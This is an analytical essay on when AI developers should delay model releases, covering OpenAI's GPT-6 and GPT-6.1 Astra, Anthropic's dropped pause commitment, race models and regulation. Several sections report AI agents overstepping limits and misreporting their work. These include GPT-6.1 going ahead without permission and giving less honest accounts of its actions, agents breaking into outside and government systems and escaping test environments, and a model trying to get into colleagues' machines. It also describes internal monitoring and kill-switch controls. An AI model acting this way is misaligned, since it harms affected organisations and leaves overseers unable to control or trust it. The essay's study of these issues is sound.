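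False alarms can affect people whose work has nothing to do with security, especially those who leave an agent running for a long time. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops with no option to review the action.

The Critical rating explains only part of this. OpenAI began the two-week pause because of the July incident, and would presumably have tightened its security even if Astra had been much weaker. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety, but also reports OpenAI's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Because the two causes overlap, outsiders can't tell how much time each added.

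The public's loss is even harder to estimate. Astra had no announced launch date, so the delay was not necessarily the 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he was right, users lost more from each week of waiting than they would have with a minor update. OpenAI measured its own losses in days and computing power but did not estimate what users lost.

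The benefit of the delay is uncertain too. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems, extend its monitoring and test whether its safeguards withstood attack, all of which could plausibly prevent harm. But it credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the data used at the start of training. Those improvements would probably have happened without the August slowdown.

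### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch it in October, and that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

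Jain described the difficulty as a balance. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the new version had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

The two are hard to separate because persistence is much of what makes an agent useful. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a website, but the password it was given no longer works. A less persistent agent stops and asks. A more persistent one might find a permitted workaround, such as preparing the update on a test copy, or it might use an administrator's password that it came across in a file. Both methods get the website updated, so developers who mainly reward an agent for finishing the job may teach it to do either.

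A rough calculation shows when persistence stops being worth it. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks, and stopping to ask costs the user $20 each time. Always asking would cost $2,000. An agent that never asks might solve 95 of the problems by permitted means and exceed its authority in the other five. It is the better choice as long as those five actions do less than $400 of damage each on average. Most might do no damage, but a single one that deleted a customer database or broke into another company's computers could cost more than persistence had saved in thousands of tasks.

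Dishonest reports make the problem worse. If an agent admits that it used the administrator's password, the user can change the password and check for damage, but a user who is told only that the website is up to date won't know to do either.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than Sol and better at staying within its limits, so more capable models don't have to be less obedient. This is an argument for waiting, since it suggests further training could fix GPT-6.1's behaviour without making the model overly cautious.

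OpenAI had already released a model with a Critical rating when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It cancelled Astra because of how the model tended to behave, not because it had crossed a new capability threshold. The Critical rating may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI wants a very high standard of alignment for models this good at hacking, since an agent that oversteps its instructions can do much more damage if it can also break into protected systems.

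Users lost less from the cancellation than the headlines suggested. They still had GPT-6 Astra, and a day later OpenAI released a smaller model, which Wheatley (2026) covered in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. OpenAI also kept much of its investment. It gave up only one finished version, and it plans to build later ones on the same base model, the product of the first stage of training. That may be why some news reports called the decision a delay and others a cancellation.

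Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* supported the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker refusing to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair for the two faults that Jain described, though withholding a new model is a different decision if models already in use have the same faults. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 to the standard of GPT-6 Astra, whose behavior had worried the AI Security Institute.

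Baronchelli also noted that the information released so far didn't show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but shouldn't be the one making it. OpenAI had published no score that GPT-6.1 needed to reach, so if the company had released the model, no outsider could have shown that it had broken a rule.

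### What changed by November

GPT-6.2 Astra, the second Astra model released to the public, came out in November. People who would have had GPT-6.1 in October therefore waited less than two months for a successor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* links to a report that OpenAI again gave the model a Critical rating for cybersecurity, with High ratings for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. By then, a Critical rating no longer delayed a release if OpenAI was satisfied with the safeguards.

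The larger change was in what OpenAI required before a model could move to the next stage. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI regards full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a distant goal, because each new level of ability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

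By mid-November, OpenAI required models and their safeguards to pass two reviews, one after research and before employees could use them, and another before public release. In the first, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. In the second, it also examines the alarms the model set off while employees were using it. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases, but said the evidence allows it to proceed with more confidence.

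Barez's comments suggest that one way to judge whether this is working is for OpenAI to show that the improvement carries over to situations it hadn't tested, because training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Records of what agents do in ordinary use inside the company are one source of such evidence, if the monitors can still read the models' reasoning.

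### What a delay leaves unprotected

Most of the known harm from OpenAI's models in these months came from inside the company. Postponing a launch doesn't prevent such harm, because staff keep training, testing and using the model.

Tests can be more dangerous than public use because testers reduce a model's safeguards, as OpenAI's testers did before the July incident. Later tests by the company suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

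OpenAI's framework had a gap because it required safeguards to minimise a model's risks during development only if the model reached the Critical threshold. Astra, the first model to do so, was not involved when other models reached Hugging Face in July, so the company had not applied the rule to the models that were. Safeguards tied to a threshold can protect outsiders from a laboratory's most capable model but not from a weaker one with too much freedom.

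The July incident was one of several. On 20 September OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Jackson criticises OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. In November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

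A delay therefore reduces the risk of unauthorised actions much less than the risk of misuse. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each month of causing a serious incident in public use and a 0.5% chance in internal use. A two-month delay avoids a public risk of about 2% but leaves an internal risk of about 1%, which could grow if testers spend the extra time on more aggressive experiments.

Developers can reduce that risk by treating internal use as a kind of release. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it thought riskiest. In August it extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If an alarm suggested a serious breach, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By November the system automatically paused any research model that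 reached the internet, and could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Even so, OpenAI did not claim that these measures would keep everything contained.

Smaller lapses can also be early signs of a problem. In an account of models that work for long periods, OpenAI described replaying internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, a model noticed that a computer it had been using was gone and, without good reason, tried to get into other employees' machines.

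A stronger objection to unrestricted internal use is that it lets a developer benefit from a model it considers too dangerous for anyone else. OpenAI, for instance, expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. The company therefore loses less from a delay than its customers do. Suppose a model would earn a developer $0.2 billion a month in sales, and using it internally is worth $0.1 billion a month in faster research. If release is delayed by a month, the public goes without the model, while the developer loses the $0.2 billion in sales but keeps the $0.1 billion research benefit.

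The size of that advantage is uncertain, but it could be large, judging by the best figures from 2026. METR calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was almost twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. At that rate, a company that withheld its models for three months but kept using them could make nearly six months of progress at the old pace. This is an upper estimate for any single delay, because METR's figure covers all the AI that Anthropic's researchers used, including models that customers already had.

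This advantage reduces the pressure on a developer to launch a model before it is safe. It also means a long delay can widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can examine or defend against. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High for self-improvement, an ability that would be most valuable, and perhaps most dangerous, inside an AI company. If the company withheld such a model from the public, the people best placed to use that ability would still have it.

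California's law and some company frameworks already partly cover internal use. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and in users' hands. To hold a company to that standard, outsiders would need to know when its staff began using a model, what the model could access, how often it exceeded its limits, and when it was released to the public.

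## Can one developer afford to wait if its rivals do not?

People who defend quick releases often argue that if one company holds its model back, a rival will soon release a similar one, so the delay prevents little harm. They also argue that the careful company loses customers, staff and influence, and that the least careful companies then determine how fast the industry moves. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's safety framework also allows for it.

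### Would a rival cause the harm anyway?

A developer that makes this argument needs evidence about when a rival will release its model, who will be able to use it and how good its safeguards will be. A rival can release quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. But OpenAI vetted users who wanted the model for advanced security work, so criminals did not get what an unguarded release of Mythos Preview would have given them.

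The answer also depends on the kind of harm. A delay may not prevent misuse, because a criminal who can't get one model may carry out the same attack with another. If the worry is that an agent will do things nobody asked for, the effect of a delay depends on how the rival's agent behaves. If customers give the same work to a rival's agent that oversteps its instructions half as often, the delay halves the number of incidents.

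In the earlier worked example, the best wait was two months, because the first month of safety work prevented $1 billion of expected harm and the second $0.5 billion, while each cost $0.4 billion in lost benefits. If a rival's equally risky model would cause half the harm anyway, the first month of waiting prevents only $0.5 billion of expected harm, which is still more than it costs. The second prevents $0.25 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer should release after one month. The first month is worthwhile if the rival would cause less than 60% of the harm, and the second only if it would cause less than 20%.

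But the rival's model may also provide half the benefit. If so, the public loses only $0.2 billion for each month the careful developer waits, and a two-month wait is best again. An estimate that includes the harm from a rival's model should also include its benefits. The developer's own losses don't shrink in the same way, because it loses the customers who turn to the rival.

### What does the careful developer lose?

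Most of the evidence that caution costs money comes from the companies themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

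Investors don't always punish caution. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, was meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement, but they showed no sign of expecting the delay to ruin the company.

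Waiting could make it harder or easier for a developer to hire and keep staff. Ambitious researchers may leave a company that falls behind. But Amodei says that many of the people Anthropic has hired came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. A company can also lose staff by moving too fast. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that several industry leaders called for slower development in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity.

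The claim about influence is the hardest to test. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that good safety practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract recruits and customers. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also to some extent for others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in September 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then widely regarded as the best model, so Anthropic had this influence without being in the lead.

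Staying in the lead also works against safety because, as Amodei acknowledges, it speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this does more harm than good if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. A company that justifies a release by the influence it will gain should therefore weigh that influence against the pressure it puts on others to keep up.

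### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

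Teams also care who wins. The model uses a number *e* for enmity, meaning how much a team minds if a rival builds the AI safely. At 0, the team is as happy as if it had won itself. At 1, it minds as much as it would mind a disaster. If there are *n* teams and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each chooses

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions, while a larger role for skill means more, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

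The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity and with μ set to 2, which means the greatest possible advantage in skill is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes this race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between teams would reduce the first column's risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

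However, a race can be safer when teams know each other's positions than when each knows only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it has a long lead can use some of that lead to work on safety.

The model covers a single race with one winner, in which the teams can't make agreements or punish each other. It describes a race to superintelligence better than an ordinary product launch, since a company that launches a month late can still sell its product and may be first with the next one. Developers that release competing products every few months also have more chances to reward each other's caution than the teams in the model do.

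### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. GovAI points out that even this version had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

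The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many people still thought Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

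Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it now lists security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic used to set strict requirements that it could relax if competitors did less, but it now sets weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

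Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the commitment is the competition argument, almost word for word. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was acting on a prediction about its competitors.

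Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Some protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve, such as the security needed to stop the most capable spy agencies, which RAND considers "currently not possible". But the old policy called for a pause if adequate protection was impossible, so the impossibility is a reason to continue only when combined with the competition argument.

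### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to version 3.0 describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
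| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to wait in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the case the competition argument is about. Its second promise applies only if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so the promise doesn't hold if even one is careless or if Anthropic is unsure about one. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

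The first promise resembles how the leading team behaves in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when every team's position is known. The larger that team's lead, the more safety precautions it can take. The promise also lets a competitor end Anthropic's obligation to wait just by catching up.

### A broken promise or an honest one?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post. According to GovAI, he saw the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as the biggest change. He emphasised how much effort the existing protections had taken and thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

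Critics dispute the word "implied". They say the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, or that the company let people believe it was. The policy's own list of past changes supports them. It describes the October 2024 version as maintaining Anthropic's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", even though that version also widened the exception for competitors. Anyone who relied on this summary would have had good reason to feel misled in 2026.

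GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they considered best. They also valued the new risk reports and the promise to adopt competitors' better protections.

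They worried about losing what the old commitment might have achieved. Breaking it would have brought public criticism and perhaps government intervention, so the commitment discouraged reckless releases. If Anthropic had paused, other companies and governments would have had a credible sign that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but announces a release anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return.

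GovAI also thought that Anthropic could have made more commitments without waiting for competitors, such as employing a minimum number of safety staff or requiring board approval before deploying its most capable models. In GovAI's view, if competition was the main obstacle, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, campaign harder for regulation.

Later events weaken the broadest version of the competition argument. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, and in September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although no rival had promised to wait. Anthropic's six-week training delay came nine months after it had dropped the commitment. Leading developers can evidently withstand waiting alone for several weeks. It is much less clear whether one could withstand a year, because none has tried.

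### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

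This exception is narrower than Anthropic's was in 2024, because it requires a competitor to have released a model, not just to be close to having one. But a promise to do better than the worst competitor can still allow a large drop in safety. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous help and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, but 15 times as many attempts would succeed as before.

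The protection against this is the condition about overall risk, which depends on OpenAI's estimate of the marginal risk. If several companies had such clauses, each could relax its safeguards slightly in response to another, and the small increases in risk could add up, as critics of the marginal-risk approach fear.

### What would let developers wait together?

Suppose two companies have equally risky models. If both wait a month, each is $0.2 billion better off, because it is less likely to be harmed by a disaster. If only one waits, each gets half that benefit, but $0.3 billion of business moves to the company that releases. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with both releasing immediately.

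| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Gains $0.2 billion | Loses $0.2 billion |
| Company releases | Gains $0.4 billion | No change |

Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both waited than if both released. An agreement to wait can solve this if the penalty for breaking it is more than $0.2 billion. If companies have a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than $0.4 billion. By comparison, California's law on frontier AI caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

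In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Such an accord may improve companies' habits, but a company that expects to gain $0.2 billion by ignoring it has little financial reason to comply.

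Competition law may be another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei has called for companies to coordinate with the government's help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything OpenAI does alone, but a joint delay carries more legal risk. Companies could reduce that risk by separately adopting the same published standard.

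### Shared limits on ability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in control while developers continue to build smarter AI. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did.

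OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one didn't. Those last two gaps would leave both companies in the two-company example with the same incentive to release.

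OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had published the company's own results a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledges that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests that companies may take fewer precautions if they can see how close the race is but have no binding agreement. If they do have an agreement, they need the same information to check that everyone is complying.

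Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but found three problems with a limit based on pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The main one is that developers measure this loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

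凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of ability that Anthropic uses. In his other example, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warns that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no drawback. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability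 to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A limit on computing power would have a similar weakness. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's law uses to define a frontier model. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world.

A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight models that reason before they answer. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year without improvement in perplexity would still yield about six months of normal progress. Companies might make even more progress if a limit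 led them to put all their effort into later stages of training.

Amodei proposes limiting speed instead. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to Anthropic, since it would accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait too. The wait applies to a company's use of its own models, where much of the danger from self-improving AI would arise, rather than to their launch.

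### Government power to block a release

A government can require every developer in its territory to wait and punish those that don't, but this removes the disadvantage of being careful only if it treats competitors alike. The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, and the later request to limit GPT-5.6 was officially voluntary. Reviews like these can find problems with a model, but a company can't count on its rivals facing the same delay.

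Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up tests of models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a particular model it found dangerous, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers in general. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft for discussion, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

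The approval requirement fits the competition argument best, because no company could gain by launching an unapproved model first. It would also give the decision to officials, who would have the same personal reasons to delay as FDA officials. A regulator could limit this problem with a deadline for its decisions and a duty to estimate the harm caused by delay.

American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. This is plausible for a single delay. The best open-weight models, some of them Chinese, were recently four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so American companies could wait 60 to 90 days and probably stay ahead. If they waited that long with every new model, they could lose their lead. Amodei therefore also wants export controls and talks with China.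 He expects a ban on obviously dangerous uses to be the easiest to agree on, common testing before release harder, and a limit on the speed of self-improvement the hardest.

Another objection is that rules written with the help of the leading companies will protect them from competition. If approval costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. The leading companies can also persuade a regulator to adopt tests they already pass, and an agreement to delay launches leaves customers with fewer new products to choose from.

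The objection is weaker against a limit on how capable models can be. Such a limit stops the most capable developers first and gives the others time to catch up, whereas a costly approval process is hardest on small companies. Lawmakers could therefore apply the strictest rules only to models above a certain level of capability, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Lawmakers would need advice from people outside the leading companies on how to measure capability, because any measure favours developers whose progress it misses.

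Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Amodei's strategy, agrees with him on both points. Because a careless company could still be sued after winning approval, a licence would give less protection to the companies that helped write the rules.

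## Is safety a cover for commercial or reputational motives?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their models because caution benefits them. Others think the same companies talk about caution but release models too soon. The first criticism covers several accusations, because a company could gain from holding a model back in at least five ways, each of which would lead it to behave differently.

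| Suspected motive | What the company would do if this were the real reason |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Announce the danger loudly, show little evidence for it, and release the model once it has the attention |
| Shortage of computing power | Hold the model back while chips are scarce, and release it when more arrive |
| Protection from copying | Keep the model away from competitors in particular, and say little about how it works |
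| Fear of scandal or lawsuits | Restrict whatever would embarrass it most, and be most cautious just after an incident |
| Rules that burden competitors | Campaign for laws that cost its rivals more than they cost the company itself |

### Who makes these charges?

The oldest charge is that developers delay releases for publicity. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused the company on Twitter of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results hard to reproduce. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, was less critical, telling readers in a view quoted by The Decoder that the staged release wasn't particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the model, but that it might set a precedent. Two Brown University graduates rebuilt the full model that August, more than two months before OpenAI released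 it. This makes the delay look less useful, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, since people often take precautions that turn out to be pointless.

Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI during much of the GPT-2 episode, later made the same charge against Anthropic. In an April 2026 podcast interview, he accused the company of "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*. Altman was not a neutral judge. Both companies were preparing to go public, OpenAI was courting dissatisfied Claude customers, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer had alleged in a leaked memo that Anthropic overstated its revenue by billions of dollars.

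Four months later OpenAI slowed the development of Astra and warned the public that the model might have Critical hacking ability. If the April warning was marketing, this one could have been too. Altman could answer that he objected to withholding a whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI released Astra within weeks and restricted only its advanced security functions. But that objection is about how to handle a dangerous model, and it doesn't support the claim that the danger was a sales pitch.

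Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted in this case.

The charge about computing power is more specific, and Understanding AI makes a good case for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February 2026 to $30 billion in early April, and the company was already lowering usage limits at the busiest hours for programmers. An early draft of the launch announcement, which Fortune obtained, reportedly described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Testers also found it most useful for jobs that run unattended for many hours, which use a lot of computing power.

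A company that is already selling everything its chips can produce may lose no revenue by withholding a model. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. If the same chips could produce either 100 million tokens an hour with Opus 4.6 or 20 million with Mythos Preview, an hour's output would sell for $2,500 either way. Anthropic hasn't published how many tokens the same chips can actually produce with each model, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay reduced its revenue.

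The release of Claude Fable 5 partly answers this charge. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and should cost about the same to run, so a shortage of chips can't explain why only Fable 5 went on general sale. A shortage could still be a reason for the nine-week wait before Fable 5 was released.

Understanding AI also raises the possibility that Anthropic was protecting a lead. Each release shows competitors what is possible, and they copied the main ideas behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months. Anthropic had blocked both OpenAI and xAI from its programming tool for breaking terms that forbid using Claude to train other models. However, it gave Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, access to Mythos Preview for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic is open about its concern over copying, since Fable 5 has filters to detect people collecting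 its answers to train a rival. Commercial and safety reasons overlap here, because a copy might lack the original's safeguards.

Fear of blame could explain some of OpenAI's caution. About two months after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions. Another such accident would have been especially embarrassing at that point. Society creates this fear partly on purpose, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a selfish reason to prevent it. But the fear distorts decisions when the blame for a harm doesn't match its severity. A company might then spend months preventing offensive answers that would make headlines, and neglect a harm that nobody could trace to its model.

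Accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms gain control over the rules meant to restrain it, became prominent in late 2025. In October David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an alarmed US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought the aim was to regulate open-weight models, such as those Meta published, out of existence.

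Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that California's SB 53, which his company had supported, exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million. That exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups, though it doesn't answer LeCun's worry about open weights. Anthropic's more recent lobbying has drawn nearly the opposite complaint. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected in October 2026 that a bill the company had drafted would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Such a bill might well serve Anthropic's interests, but it would do so by giving all the leading developers more freedom, whereas Sacks had accused the company of wanting more regulation.

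### Do companies profess caution and release too soon?

Journalists and former employees have documented several cases in which commercial pressure seems to have shortened safety work. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into about a week that May, and invited staff to a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful. Shortly after resigning as joint head of OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

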